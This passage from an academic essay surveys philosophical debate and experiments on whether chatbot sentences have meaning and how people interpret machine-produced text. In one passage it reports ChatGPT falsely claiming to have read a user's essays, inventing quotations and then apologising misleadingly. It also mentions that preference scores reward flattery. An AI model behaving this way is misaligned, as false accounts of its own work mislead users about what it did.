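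The literary theorist Stanley Fish used a similar example, a rock that seems to have "help" carved into it. Anyone who learns that erosion made the marks will stop interpreting them, and has no reason to search for a person in trouble. This shows nobody meant anything by the marks, but it is less clear that they lack sentence meaning. The critic Toril Moi objects that we immediately recognise the words in the sand as words, and asks how she is supposed to turn them back into mere marks. *Against Theory, now with bots!* replies that a reader's experience cannot determine whether signs have meaning. That is a fair reply to Moi, but the conventions of English might determine whether they do, even if neither a reader's experience nor an author's intention does.

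Equating meaning with intention also rules out Grice's distinction between sentence meaning and speaker meaning. Katz raises a related difficulty. A student who imitates academic prose to satisfy a teacher may write an essay whose best interpretation she would not recognise as what she intended.

### A parrot, dice, ELIZA and a chatbot

The sea has no connection with the English language, so the wave poem may be a poor guide to other sources of unintended text.

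A parrot that has learned from its owner to say "Shut the door" presumably means nothing by it. But it makes those sounds because people used them to ask for a door to be shut, and a visitor in the next room would hear a request in English. In this respect the parrot is more like a recording of speech than like a wave that happens to leave marks shaped like words in the sand.

Now suppose someone writes an English word on each face of several dice and rolls "Shakespeare was born". The words come from a person who knew them, but nothing except luck put them in this order. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, discuss the equivalent in software, a unigram model. It picks each word at random according to how common the word is, and ignores the words around it. The probability of a sequence is therefore just the product of the probabilities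 of its words:

P(Shakespeare) × P(was) × P(born) = P(born) × P(was) × P(Shakespeare)

The model is exactly as likely to produce "born was Shakespeare" as the same words in a sensible order. Lederman and Mahowald argue that the model's individual words can have meaning and refer to things, but its longer expressions have no meaning, even when they happen to look like sentences.

ELIZA is different because Weizenbaum composed its templates. Stone and Stojnić discuss similar cases, such as a bank's form letter or an automatic sign at a railway station, whose meaning comes from the people who designed the system. The letter's designers need not have met the customer it addresses as "you". Weizenbaum wrote the beginning of the question that followed "Bullies", and the user supplied the rest. Neither intended the whole question, but Weizenbaum designed the template to produce an English question.

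Today's chatbots have no such templates. When ChatGPT refers to a user's essays as "those pieces", no developer has decided that it should mention them or chosen those words. Stone and Stojnić conclude that its sentences cannot get their meaning from its designers the way a form letter does. If they have meaning, it must come from the human texts the model was trained on, the way the model works, or both.

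### The argument that chatbots' output is meaningless

Stone and Stojnić set out the philosophical dispute as three claims that cannot all be true:

- Chatbots' output is meaningful.
- Output is meaningful only if its producer has communicative intentions.
- Chatbots have no communicative intentions.

In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) deny that chatbot output is meaningful, because they hold that meaning requires communicative intentions and that chatbots lack them. According to Stone and Stojnić, Ostertag (2023) and Titus (2024) also defend this conclusion in detail. Grice made intentions essential to speaker meaning, but Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that an utterance needs them even to have its literal meaning.

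Hattiangadi and Schoubye begin with ambiguity. Sita sees something stuck in a window, thinks it is an animal, and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment. Her remark would be true if "bat" meant the sports equipment, but Hattiangadi and Schoubye think most people would judge it false. If so, her intention determines what "bat" means here, even though her listeners have a more sensible interpretation available. Hattiangadi and Schoubye also consider "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses." Either woman could be wearing the glasses, and either could own them. They think only the speaker's intention can settle which reading is correct.

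These examples might show only that intentions settle doubtful cases, so they add a more general argument. Marks and sounds have no meaning in themselves, and the same marks could belong to many possible languages. Conventions give them a meaning in English, but something must connect a particular utterance with those conventions. "There is something in the boot" is about a car in British English and footwear in Canadian English, and the speaker's intention determines which variety she is using. The intention need not be conscious, as long as her thought about the car explains her choice of words.

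Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that chatbots lack even these simple intentions, based on how a language model processes text. The program splits the text into fragments according to how often they occur, not what they mean, and replaces each fragment with a number. It treats "bat" the same way whether the word refers to the animal or the sports equipment. They argue that the rest of the program would work the same way whether the numbers stood for English or for the brain activity of a fish. If someone asks Sita for directions to New York University, she remembers which train goes there and chooses words to express this. A model calculates which fragments are likely to come next, so they argue that if it intends anything, it intends to predict text.

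The point about "bat" applies only to the first stage of processing, because later stages take the surrounding words into account. Stone and Stojnić describe how training separates the "racket" that occurs near "tennis" and "serve" from the one that occurs near "din" and "banging", and they cite strong evidence that language models distinguish word senses. The argument from prediction is also doubtful, since a program may have to represent much else to predict well. But distinguishing two senses of a word is not the same as intending to tell someone something.

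Stone and Stojnić give a better reason to doubt that chatbots have communicative intentions. Developers train chatbots to produce replies that score highly on a model of human raters' preferences. The scores depend on a mixture of qualities, including flattery, so the chatbot won't necessarily favour texts that convey one particular proposition. They also reflect past raters' preferences rather than the current user's beliefs. It is hard to see what in such a score would correspond to the intention Grice required, which the user is meant to recognise. Stone and Stojnić think such intentions are no easier to find in newer systems that reason step by step or retrieve documents before they answer.

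Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that people learn true things from chatbots. They explain this by comparing the output to an ant's trail in the sand that happens to look like the sentence "A bat is stuck in the window". Someone who knows how the trail was made may still automatically read it as English. In effect, she pretends that a competent speaker produced it, though she will admit if pressed that it means nothing. Hattiangadi and Schoubye call the meaning she gives it *ersatz meaning*.

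Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that readers do the same with a chatbot. If a user asks whether any mammals can fly and the chatbot prints that a bat can, she takes "bat" to mean the animal, since the answer would otherwise be irrelevant and obviously false. She can do this because people interpret any expression by assuming that its producer is rational and cooperative. If they are right, readers need the presumption of cooperation to understand the plain meaning of a chatbot's words, as well as to find hidden hints and purposes in them.

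If Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right, someone who checks a train time with a chatbot and sincerely thinks the sentence on the screen is true has read more meaning into it than is warranted. Almost everyone who uses chatbots would then show the Eliza effect, and the term would no longer distinguish these users from someone who thinks ELIZA understands her. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could reply that such users are only pretending, but it seems unlikely that most would agree.

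### Stone and Stojnić: meaning by convention

Stone and Stojnić agree that chatbots probably lack communicative intentions but deny that meaning requires them. Their first examples are human mistakes. Suppose a quiz contestant wants to say that cats belong to the family Felidae but accidentally says "rats". Her answer is meaningful but false, so she loses the point, even though she never intended to say "rats". In another case, a doctor writes "Don't forget the test at 4pm" to a child but accidentally sends it to a nurse. If the nurse tests a patient at four, the nurse can fairly claim to have followed the doctor's instructions.

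These cases are good evidence that a sentence can mean something its speaker did not intend. They are weaker evidence that a sentence can have meaning when nobody intends anything, because the contestant and the doctor were both trying to communicate in English. To extend the argument to chatbots, Stone and Stojnić need to explain what gives words their meaning other than a speaker's intention.

They propose that it depends on how the speaker came to produce the word. People learn each word from others, in a chain that goes back to whoever coined it, and store it in memory. The "racket" in tennis comes from Arabic through French, while the "racket" that means noise comes from a Middle English imitation of a sound. A speaker has used whichever one their mind selected, often unconsciously, while producing the sentence. Their account also explains the judgement about Sita's bat, since she presumably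 selected the word for the animal.

A language model likewise acquires its words from texts that people wrote and selects among them when it produces a sentence, whereas a wave does neither. Stone and Stojnić can therefore agree with Knapp and Michaels that the marks on the beach are not words, and still hold that "Madrid is the capital of Spain" is a true English sentence when a chatbot prints it. They compare the chatbot to a chess program, whose output counts as moves in the game even though the program does not intend to follow the rules.

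Pronouns are harder to explain this way, because their reference changes from one occasion to another. Stone and Stojnić argue that rules of language settle their reference too. One of their examples is "Margaret Thatcher admires Ronald Reagan, and George W. Bush absolutely worships her." People hear "her" as a mistaken reference to Reagan, even if the speaker obviously meant Thatcher. If the speaker's intention fixed the reference, people should easily hear it as Thatcher. But the rules allow some sentences more than one reading. In "Phil tickled Stanley, and Liz poked him", Liz may have poked Phil because of what he did, or she may have poked Stanley as well. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could still ask what makes a chatbot's sentence mean one rather than the other.

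Stone and Stojnić take their chatbot evidence from Amanda Guinzburg's 2025 conversation with ChatGPT, which claimed to have read essays of hers that it had not retrieved. ChatGPT had promised to judge the essays "by reading them". Anyone who criticises that promise has to take "them" as referring to her essays and the sentence as a false description of what the program would do. When Guinzburg objected to its invented quotations, ChatGPT apologised and said that it could usually read articles on the website Medium but had been unable to retrieve one from Substack. The apology was also misleading, because ChatGPT had not read the Medium articles either. Stone and Stojnić argue that these statements would not count as false unless they had their ordinary meanings.

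People who deny that the output has meaning can describe the same failure by saying that ChatGPT produced strings of words that readers tend to interpret as claims, and that those claims would be false. Stone and Stojnić find this description cumbersome, and worry that such reasoning could end up making all meaning, including that of human speech, a matter of the reader's interpretation. The description could still be correct, since a critic can object to the beliefs a text encourages whether or not the text itself means anything. The example shows that treating chatbots' sentences as meaningful is natural and useful, but it does not refute Hattiangadi and Schoubye.

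If Stone and Stojnić are right, someone who believed ChatGPT's statement that it was reading every word understood the statement correctly, and her only mistake was to trust it. They count this mistake as part of the Eliza effect because the plain meaning of the text encourages users to misunderstand what the program can do.

They also imagine the same conversation coming from a large team of people working very fast, a simple program that stitches together passages from other texts, and ChatGPT. They hold that the sentences would mean the same thing in all three cases. A reader who thought someone meant the sentences could still be right about the team and wrong about the simple program.

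### Cappelen and Dever: revising the theory of meaning

The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever (2025) resolve the conflict by attributing communicative intentions to chatbots. Stone and Stojnić quote their "Whole Hog Thesis", according to which ChatGPT is "a full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent" on a par with humans. On this view, it makes assertions, asks questions, and has beliefs and desires. Cappelen and Dever think philosophers built their theories of mind and communication around humans and should revise them to fit other kinds of speaker.

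Cappelen and Dever rely partly on the fact that users constantly attribute knowledge and purposes to ChatGPT. They consider these attributions reliable enough that philosophers should be cautious about rejecting them. However, some ELIZA users seem to have made similar attributions to a program that plainly did not deserve them. ChatGPT supports such attributions across a far wider range of questions and tasks, so the comparison does not show that they are false, but it does show that they need more support than the fact that people find them natural. Stone and Stojnić object that Cappelen and Dever do not explain what a chatbot's communicative intentions would consist of, or where Grice's account of such intentions goes wrong.

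In a 2021 book, Cappelen and Dever had made a more limited proposal, that a program's word can refer to whatever was the main causal source of the information associated with that word in the training data. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that millions of people are called Muhammad. If most of the information associated with the name came from a famous boxer, a program telling another Muhammad his credit score would be referring to the boxer.

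### Words that inherit their reference

Other philosophers and linguists ask whether the individual words of a chatbot, which learns from text alone, can refer to people or things it has never encountered. In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) argue that this text has a "natural history" of human use, which may be enough to connect the chatbot's words with the world.

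Hattiangadi and Schoubye adapt an example from Mandelkern and Linzen. A student called Lucy first hears of the Italian mathematician Giuseppe Peano when she reads on a website that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, which was actually proved by Kurt Gödel. When Lucy repeats the claim to her teacher, she says something false about Peano, so she has referred to him even though her only belief about him is wrong. She can do this because she got the name from people who already used it for him. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that a language model gets names in much the same way.

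Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that Lucy also intends to use the name as others do. They cite the philosopher Saul Kripke, who pointed out that someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark is no longer referring to the emperor. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that any such intention must be very slight, little more than belonging to a community that uses the language, and they see no clear argument that language models cannot have it.

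Steffen Koch has also used Kripke's theory to argue that names in a chatbot's output refer to what they usually refer to. Green, in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, considers this strategy needlessly controversial. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* denies that the chains of use extend to a language model, but holds that the model's output can still have meaning and be true or false.

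A chatbot's sentences might not have meaning even if its words refer, as the unigram model shows. To address this, Lederman and Mahowald distinguish the basic meaning of an author's original text from the derivative meaning of copies. They examine the view that a language model is like a library, a technology that transmits information without having beliefs or intentions. Language models also produce new sentences, which libraries don't. Lederman and Mahowald argue that these sentences can have derivative meaning too, because a model, unlike dice, tends to produce text that people can understand using the conventions of the language.

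Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that the model responds only to statistical patterns. If people had written the same texts in a language where every word meant something different, training would have produced the same model and the same output. But a photocopier would also print the same marks whatever the original meant, and they accept that a photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* has meaning. A process can therefore preserve meaning without detecting it. It is still disputed whether a new sentence from the model preserves any meaning, since no author wrote it and meant something by it.

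Lederman and Mahowald also found a case that the comparison with a library does not easily explain. They asked GPT-4 to invent a new name for a real historical figure and describe the person's life. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who played a critical role in the French Revolution and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction, a description that fits Robespierre. The name had never referred to him before, so they argue that it could refer to him only if GPT-4 intended it to. Stone and Stojnić disagree. They imagine a friend who plays the same game and writes that description, but has confused Robespierre with another revolutionary, Paul Barras. They think the text would still be about Robespierre, and conclude that the description fixes whom the name refers to, whatever the writer intended.

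### Which attributions are correct

| View | Does a chatbot's sentence have meaning? | Does the chatbot mean something by it? |
|---|---|---|
| Knapp and Michaels | Only if the chatbot has intentions | Only if it has intentions |
| Hattiangadi and Schoubye | No, readers supply an ersatz meaning | No |
| Stone and Stojnić | Yes, by convention | Probably not |
| Mandelkern and Linzen | Its words can refer as they do in human use | Left open |
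| Lederman and Mahowald | Yes, derived from human texts | Not if it is like a library, but invented names suggest that it may have intentions |
| Cappelen and Dever | Yes | Yes |

The case for sentence meaning is stronger than the case for speaker meaning. A chatbot's words come from human use, it combines them according to the conventions of the language, and people can check whether its sentences are true. These points hold whether or not the chatbot has intentions. A reader who takes "Madrid is the capital of Spain" as a true sentence is therefore probably understanding the sentence without reading intent into it. If she adds that the chatbot meant to inform her, she makes a further claim, which Cappelen and Dever would accept and Hattiangadi and Schoubye would reject.

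Cappelen and Dever's thesis is about ChatGPT, so even it does not support attributing speaker meaning to ELIZA. The user was probably right to read the reply to "Bullies" as a question about her boyfriend. If she thought "the doctor" was suggesting that he bullies her, she was attributing to the program something nobody meant.

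## How people interpret language they believe a machine produced

Researchers can test the reasoning version of the Gricean explanation against the habit version by giving everyone the same words and telling only some people that a machine produced them. If those people interpret the words differently from the rest, that favours the reasoning version.

Researchers have tested how people interpret ambiguous messages, irony and nonsensical sentences that they believe a machine produced. Most of these experiments measure what people take a text to convey, not whether they think a mind produced it.

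### Alerts that leave something out

People can work out what a machine has left unsaid, even in a hurry. In *Must AI Spell It Out?*, Das, Demberg and Feit (2026) asked 114 people to monitor four delivery drones. The screen showed 24 constantly changing numbers, such as each drone's battery level and altitude. Participants had to click on any number that passed a critical threshold, with no flashing or colour change to alert them. Before each scene, which lasted about 17 seconds, they read a briefing that covered some of the problems to come. A voice assistant then warned of problems during the scene.

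About half the participants had an assistant that named each problem in full, as in "drone 3, battery low", until it ran out of time. The other assistant modeled what the listener already knew. If the briefing had mentioned drone 3's battery, this assistant could say only "battery low" and use the saved time to warn of another problem.

After these shortened alerts, participants' first click was correct 92.7 per cent of the time, compared with 29 per cent for someone relying on the literal words alone. By the end of the scene, participants had found an intended problem after 95.3 per cent of the shortened alerts and 97.9 per cent of the full ones. With the shortened alerts, they found it about half a second sooner measured from the start of the alert, but 0.62 seconds later measured from the end, which suggests that filling in the missing part took some effort.

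The assistant's model of its listener comes from the Rational Speech Act framework, which treats Gricean inference as a calculation with probabilities. When a listener hears the utterance *u*, the probability that the speaker meant *p* is

L(p | u) ∝ S(u | p) × P(p)

Here S(u | p) is the probability that the speaker would choose those words to convey *p*, and P(p) is how likely *p* seemed before anyone spoke. A participant who expects trouble with drone 3's battery, and with no other battery, starts with a high P(p), so she can understand "battery low" with hardly any theory of how the assistant chooses its words. Participants relied on such expectations. Before each scene, they marked whether each number would become critical, choosing "no", "maybe" or "yes". Among the numbers that an alert could refer to, each step up this scale raised a number's odds of being clicked first by 58 per cent,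 after allowing for its value on the screen.

This result favours neither version. Everyone in the experiment had an AI assistant, so there is no human speaker to compare it with. Participants also had good reasons to expect relevant alerts, because the researchers told them that the assistant would help them and that it had received the same briefing as they had. Someone who reasons about her partner would presume cooperation for those reasons, and someone acting from habit would presume it anyway. The result is not an example of the Eliza effect either, because the assistant's program did select its words to suit what the listener knew, and participants who relied on that were not reading too much into them.

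### The same message from ChatGPT or from a person

Listeners sometimes don't draw the usual inferences from what a person says. Someone who hears "the tall glass" usually expects a shorter glass nearby, since otherwise the word "tall" would be unnecessary. *A model of rational interlocutors* (2026) describes an experiment on this kind of inference. Listeners who were given no special introduction to the speaker drew the inference. Others were told that the speaker had an impairment that causes language and social problems, and they heard the speaker misname objects and repeatedly give redundant descriptions. These listeners showed no sign of the inference, apparently because they no longer believed that the speaker had chosen the extra word for a reason. Similarly, when a fluent speaker hesitates, listeners may anticipate a particular continuation, but they do so less when the speaker has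 a stutter.

If people treat programs in the same way, they should draw fewer inferences from a program's words when they don't expect it to choose them carefully. Mayn, Loy and Demberg (2024), in *Capable but not cooperative?*, tested this with a game. Participants saw three objects, such as a red square, a red circle and something that was not red, along with a message that ChatGPT had supposedly sent to identify one of them. They knew that ChatGPT could send only "red", "green", "circle" or "triangle".

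Suppose the message is "red", which literally fits both the square and the circle. A speaker who meant the circle could have identified it unambiguously by saying "circle", but a speaker who meant the square had no better option than "red". A listener who reasons this through will favour the square.

Unlike the drone task, the game gives the listener no reason to expect one object rather than another, so everything depends on how she thinks the speaker chooses words. Let *q* be the probability that a speaker who meant the circle would say "red" anyway. The probability that "red" refers to the square is then

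1 / (1 + q)

If the speaker always picks the clearest message, *q* is 0 and the listener can be certain. If the speaker chooses at random between the two true messages, *q* is 1/2 and the probability is two-thirds. A listener who never considers the alternative message in effect sets *q* to 1, so her probability is one-half.

Participants divided 100 points among the objects based on how likely each was to be the one ChatGPT meant. Mayn and colleagues also asked them to explain one of their answers. They then compared the participants' answers with those from an earlier study of the same game, in which participants believed the speaker was another adult or a four-year-old child.

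| Supposed speaker | Average points for the implied object | Explained the inference | Guessed between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another adult | 70.8 | 17 of 40 | 16 of 40 |
| ChatGPT | 60.4 | 11 of 40 | 20 of 40 |
| A four-year-old child | 56.8 | 6 of 40 | 23 of 40 |

People interpreted ChatGPT's messages more literally than an adult's, and only slightly less literally than a child's. The difference from the adult was statistically reliable. But the adult and child results came from an earlier study, so participants were not randomly assigned to ChatGPT or a human speaker, and the groups may have differed in other ways.

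Participants' answers to a later question suggest that their choices in the game did not come from doubting that ChatGPT could manage the reasoning. The researchers explained what a good speaker would have to work out and asked how likely ChatGPT was to be capable of it. The average answer was 4.05 out of 5, and most of those who answered 5 had favoured the implied object very little, if at all, during the game.

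Mayn and colleagues suggest two reasons for the mismatch. Some participants may not have seen the inference themselves until the researchers explained it, so their literal answers were not evidence of how they viewed ChatGPT. Others may have thought ChatGPT could choose the most helpful message but not assumed that it had. Participants knew only that ChatGPT had generated the messages, and had no sense of working with it towards a shared goal.

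The second reason fits Grice well, because his driver has to presume that the passer-by is following the cooperative principle, not just that he is clever enough to. On balance the result favours the reasoning version, since the supposed source changed how people interpreted the same messages. It may also explain why the drone watchers did so much better. They could fill in most of what was missing from their briefing, whereas the game's players had to ask why the speaker had chosen one word over another.

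Two small pilot studies by the linguist Rick Nouwen give a different impression. Nouwen (2024), in *Human Agency & Theories of Machine*, used a similar game with pictures of fruit and let participants answer that the bot had made an error. As the habit version predicts, 96 per cent of responses still followed the pragmatic reasoning, about the same as the 94 per cent for words that people had supposedly chosen.

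The other pilot concerned the word "some". Someone who has looked at all the files and says that some suspects have a criminal record implies that not all of them do, but someone who has only skimmed a report may not know about the rest. Nouwen varied how much knowledge a bot claimed to have. Participants took "some" to mean "not all" in every response when the bot claimed to be well informed, and in 73 per cent of responses when it did not. They apparently took the bot's knowledge into account, which is closer to the reasoning version. Nouwen gives no sample sizes and calls the evidence suggestive, so neither pilot carries much weight against the larger experiments.

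### Irony from an AI companion

The Gricean explanation depends on whether readers assume that a program is cooperating, and their interpretation of apparent irony can show whether they do. Suppose someone tells a program that she has eaten fried chicken all day, and it replies, "You ate so healthily!" A reader who assumes the program is cooperating will take the reply as irony, while one who thinks the program has failed will take it as a misunderstanding.

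Rao, Wu and Cai (2025), in *Neural Dynamics of AI-attributed Irony Reveal a Partial Intentional Stance*, gave 59 Mandarin speakers 80 short dialogues. In half, the reply contradicted what came before it. The researchers told 30 participants that both speakers were human and the other 29 that the replies came from someone's AI companion. Both groups read the same replies, which the researchers had written.

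Participants later classified the replies that did not fit. Those who believed their companion was an AI called these replies ironic 634 times, compared with 842 times in the human group, and called them misunderstandings 455 times, compared with 177. They also attributed the replies to politeness less often, although that difference fell just short of statistical significance. When participants did find irony, the group they were in made no difference to whether they thought it was sarcastic or humorous.

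The effect of the label favours the reasoning version, because the same contradiction looked more like a mistake when it was attributed to a machine. However, irony was still the most common interpretation of the AI's replies. The habit version can explain that, but so can the reasoning version if participants knew that chatbots can produce jokes. Participants were also reading other people's conversations and had told the companion nothing about themselves, so they had none of the personal involvement of ELIZA's users. Rao and colleagues add that some of the invented dialogues may have seemed unnatural, and that participants may have been more willing to blame an AI than a person for this.

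In an older experiment, done before large language models, Akira Utsumi and colleagues found instead that people rated a computer's irony about as ironic, and as intentional, as a person's. Rao and colleagues suggest that people responded automatically to simple programs, while more capable ones make them consider what they are dealing with. If so, habit would explain how people responded to ELIZA better than how they respond to present-day chatbots. But the experiments also differed in language, design and the kind of irony, so comparing them is only weak evidence for this.

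### Brain responses within the first second

People may first interpret a sentence out of habit and then correct themselves. Judgements collected after an experiment cannot reveal that first interpretation, because participants have had time to think, but electrodes on the scalp can detect responses to a word within a fraction of a second. One such response, the N400, is a negative shift in voltage about 400 milliseconds after a word, and it is larger when the word does not fit its context. Another, the P600, is a later positive shift that researchers associate with the effort of reanalysing a sentence.

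Before their work on irony, Rao and colleagues ran two experiments on how people respond to plain errors. In one, 58 Mandarin speakers read sentences that were sometimes absurd, such as one about setting the moon instead of the clock. Half believed a language model had produced the sentences, and had chatted with GPT-4 for about three minutes beforehand to make this convincing. The other half believed people had produced them. The absurd words produced an N400 effect about half as large in the language-model group (0.57 microvolts, compared with 1.13). Within that group, the effect was larger among participants who thought such models' knowledge resembled human knowledge.

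Another 56 participants read grammatical errors, such as "tomorrow" in a sentence about something that had already happened. The errors produced a P600 when participants attributed them to a language model but not when they attributed them to people. Rao and colleagues conclude that people expect language models to be unreliable about facts but precise about grammar. The evidence about grammar is weaker, because the difference between the groups was only marginally significant. The same kind of error had also produced a P600 in earlier studies of ordinary reading, so it is odd that errors attributed to people did not produce one here.

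A study from a separate laboratory supports the finding about absurd sentences. In *Who Wrote the Story?*, Chládková, Svoboda and Filip (2026) had 38 Czech speakers read two human-written fairy tales and told them that an AI had generated one. A quarter of the 130 sentences in each story ended with a word that made no sense. These words produced a smaller N400 in the story with the AI label. Every participant read a story under each label, and the researchers varied which story had the AI label, so differences between groups of people cannot explain the result. Chládková and colleagues think that readers predict upcoming words less strongly when they believe an AI is the author.

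The irony experiment found a similar effect. Ironic remarks normally produce a larger brain response than literal ones at about 200 milliseconds and again during the P600 window. Both differences were smaller when participants believed the remark came from an AI. The later difference was 0.35 microvolts for a supposed AI and 0.62 for a supposed human.

The label changed people's responses within half a second, which is evidence against the idea that people first read out of habit, ignoring the source, and only later correct for what they know. The results are weaker evidence against the idea that habit takes over when people forget the source, because the researchers told participants who or what had written the text just before they read it, which probably kept the source in their minds. A user absorbed in a long conversation about her father may not be thinking about the program at all.

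A smaller response is also hard to interpret. Rao and colleagues interpret the smaller P600 for AI irony as a sign that readers put less effort into recovering an intended meaning. But among participants who believed the AI was real, the P600 was also smaller in those who considered AI more sincere or trustworthy, and the researchers interpret this as a sign that they understood the irony more easily. Both interpretations could be correct, but the size of the response alone does not show whether someone attributed less intention or attributed it more easily. The N400 does not measure attributed intention either. A strange word may surprise a reader less because she expects mistakes or is paying less attention.

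### Choosing words for a computer

People also adapt what they say when they believe their partner is a computer. Much of the early evidence concerns how often people repeat their partner's terms, for example by calling a sofa a "couch" because the partner did. According to Mayn and colleagues, a 2011 study by Holly Branigan and colleagues found that people did this more with a computer than with a human. They also did it more with an older computer than with a modern one, presumably because they thought a limited machine was less likely to know other words.

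Listeners made similar allowances for computers. An instruction such as "Give me the book on the right" may refer to the speaker's right or the listener's. In 2011 Nicholas Duran and colleagues found that listeners were more willing to adopt the speaker's point of view when they believed the speaker was a computer, even though doing so took more effort.

By 2023 this pattern had changed. Jia Loy and Vera Demberg found that people described locations from their own point of view more often when their partner was a computer than when it was a human, and more often for a modern computer than for an older one. Loy and Demberg think people now see computers as capable enough to adapt to them. Research on grammar shows a similar trend. In 2003 Branigan's group found that people sometimes copied a computer's sentence structures more than a person's. Benjamin Cowan and colleagues found no difference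 in 2015, and a 2017 study by Evelien Heyselaar and colleagues suggested that people copied a person's more.

People's beliefs about a computer's goals also affect how they communicate with it. In a 2023 study by Paola Peña and colleagues, participants described objects in a grid so that a partner could pick them out. They took more account of what the partner could see when the partner was a human rather than a computer. This difference disappeared when the researchers stressed that the computer partner shared the participants' goal and was separate from the system running the experiment.

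These findings fit the reasoning version of the explanation, since people adjusted to what they thought a particular computer could do and changed their behaviour as computers improved. A fixed habit of treating every partner alike would not produce that pattern. But most of these studies are about speaking, and the habit version is about how people interpret what they hear or read, so someone can choose simple words for a computer and still find hidden meaning in its reply.

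People who repeated an old computer's words assumed that it understood very little, which is nearly the opposite of the Eliza effect. People who expect a modern computer to adopt their point of view credit it with more, but they may be right to. Mayn and colleagues point out that participants could assume that the developers had built this ability into a program for spatial tasks. Participants could believe the software does this without believing that it means or understands anything.

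### Breaches of the maxims as a sign of a machine

In a Turing test, people have to infer from the conversation whether they are talking to a person or a program. Saygin and Cicekli (2002), in *Pragmatics in human-computer conversation*, used data from the Loebner Prize, an annual contest in which programs took such tests. They examined how breaches of the cooperative principle and its maxims related to a program's success in imitating human conversation. They argued that the hardest part of building a good conversational program would be modelling the ability to cooperate.

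Breaches of different Gricean maxims had different effects on how human a program seemed. Jacquet et al., in *Cooperation in Online Conversations*, followed up on this finding for the maxims of quantity, relation and manner. They proposed recording how long people take to respond to each remark, to measure how hard the remark was to understand. A slow response could reveal a breach even when the person understood the remark anyway and didn't complain.

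These results come from a period when programs often failed to follow the conversation. Now that GPT-4.5 has passed a Turing test, breaches of the maxims are no longer a dependable way to identify the best programs. They were never a simple test even for weak programs, because the judges who took ELIZA for an uncooperative person noticed the breaches and attributed them to a human motive.

Turing tests favour neither version of the Gricean explanation, because both are about how people interpret a text when they already have a belief about its source. The tests do show that people can treat an irrelevant reply as a failure instead of looking for its hidden point. But judges in a Turing test are looking for failures, so they may stop presuming cooperation much sooner than someone using a chatbot for advice or company.

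### Interpretation without belief in a mind

People can work out what a message conveys without believing that the sender has a mind, a possibility Nouwen calls "pragmatics without mentalising". Nouwen suggests that they can ask what an idealised speaker would mean by the words, then adjust the answer to fit what they know about the machine. It can be reasonable, for example, to assume that a bank's chatbot has information about the bank's charges, but it is less reasonable to credit a language model with the beliefs behind a remark such as "I have fifty emails in my inbox".

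The reference game shows how this could work. A player can reason that a sensible speaker would have said "circle" for the circle, and so choose the square, without deciding whether ChatGPT intended anything. One participant in the drone experiment wrote of having to "decipher" incomplete alerts from the earlier briefing, which sounds more like solving a puzzle than taking a hint from someone.

People can also apply Grice's maxims to a machine as they would to any product. In *Human-AI Interactions Through A Gricean Lens*, 23 people used Amazon's voice assistant Alexa, then rated and discussed its performance. They judged it by the maxims and sometimes referred to them explicitly. This need not mean they thought Alexa was trying to tell them something, since a cook can complain that a recipe is unclear or leaves out necessary information without attributing any intent to the recipe.

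The answer options can obscure this distinction. Rao and colleagues treat "irony" as a sign that a participant saw deliberate intent in the AI's reply, and "misunderstanding" as a sign that they saw an unintended error. But a participant could choose "irony" because the sentence sounds ironic, whatever produced it. Anyone who says that a program misunderstood a remark about fried chicken may be assuming that it normally understands such remarks. The researchers did not ask about either belief separately.

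Brain imaging provides some evidence about when people start thinking about a mind. Rao and colleagues discuss a 2023 study by Wei and colleagues, which examined brain regions people use to reason about what others think. Chatbot text engaged these regions when participants were trying to judge whether they were dealing with a person or a machine. Even when participants' ratings did not distinguish the chatbot from a human, a computer analysis of activity in these regions could. But the chatbot's sentences differed from the human ones, so the analysis may have detected differences in wording rather than a hidden judgement about who had a mind.

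## Making sense of random answers and vague statements

In most of the experiments on drones, games and irony, somebody had chosen the messages or designed the program that chose them, so there was often a point for people to find. In the late 1950s, however, the sociologist Harold Garfinkel had students ask a counsellor about their personal problems and used a table of random numbers to determine the replies. The students still came away with advice. If people can make sense of random replies, a program like ELIZA may need to contribute very little, because its user supplies the meaning.

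### Advice from a table of random numbers

*Common Sense Knowledge of Social Structures* (Garfinkel, 1959) describes ten undergraduates who thought they were helping a psychiatry department explore alternatives to psychotherapy. Each student described a serious problem to a supposed trainee counsellor in the next room, then asked at least ten yes-or-no questions over an intercom. After a standard pause, the counsellor said "My answer is yes" or "My answer is no". The student then unplugged the intercom and recorded comments on the answer before asking the next question. Garfinkel had fixed the sequence of answers beforehand, so the answers had no connection with the questions.

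He printed two of the conversations. One student was Jewish and dating a gentile woman, which his father seemed to dislike. The other had poor grades in physics and wondered whether to switch to mathematics. Both students received the same first nine answers.

| Answer | The student with the girlfriend | The physics student |
|---|---|---|
| No | Should I go on dating her? | Should I change my major? |
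| Yes | Should I discuss it further with my father? | Could I get the degree, although it requires nuclear physics? |
| Yes | If he agrees but seems not to mean it, should I still date her? | Could I improve my study habits? |
| Yes | If so, should my mother talk to him? | Do I have enough incentive to get the degree? |
| No | Should I tell her about the trouble at home? | Could I study successfully at home? |
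| No | If we plan to marry, is it fair to ask her to convert? | Should I come to school every evening to study? |
| Yes | Should we bring up our children in a neutral religion? | Should I study in the campus library? |
| No | Should we move away from our parents? | Can I develop good enough study habits? |
| No | Should we tell the children about our religious difference, or let them think we always shared the new religion? | Can I still get the degree? |

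The first student expected a "no" to his third question. When he got a "yes", he suggested that the counsellor did not quite know what his father was like. His ninth question offered two alternatives, so the "no" he received did not clearly answer it. He took it as a rejection of the second alternative, and so as support for his own opinion. He said that he more or less agreed, because the children would find out anyway and ought to be told.

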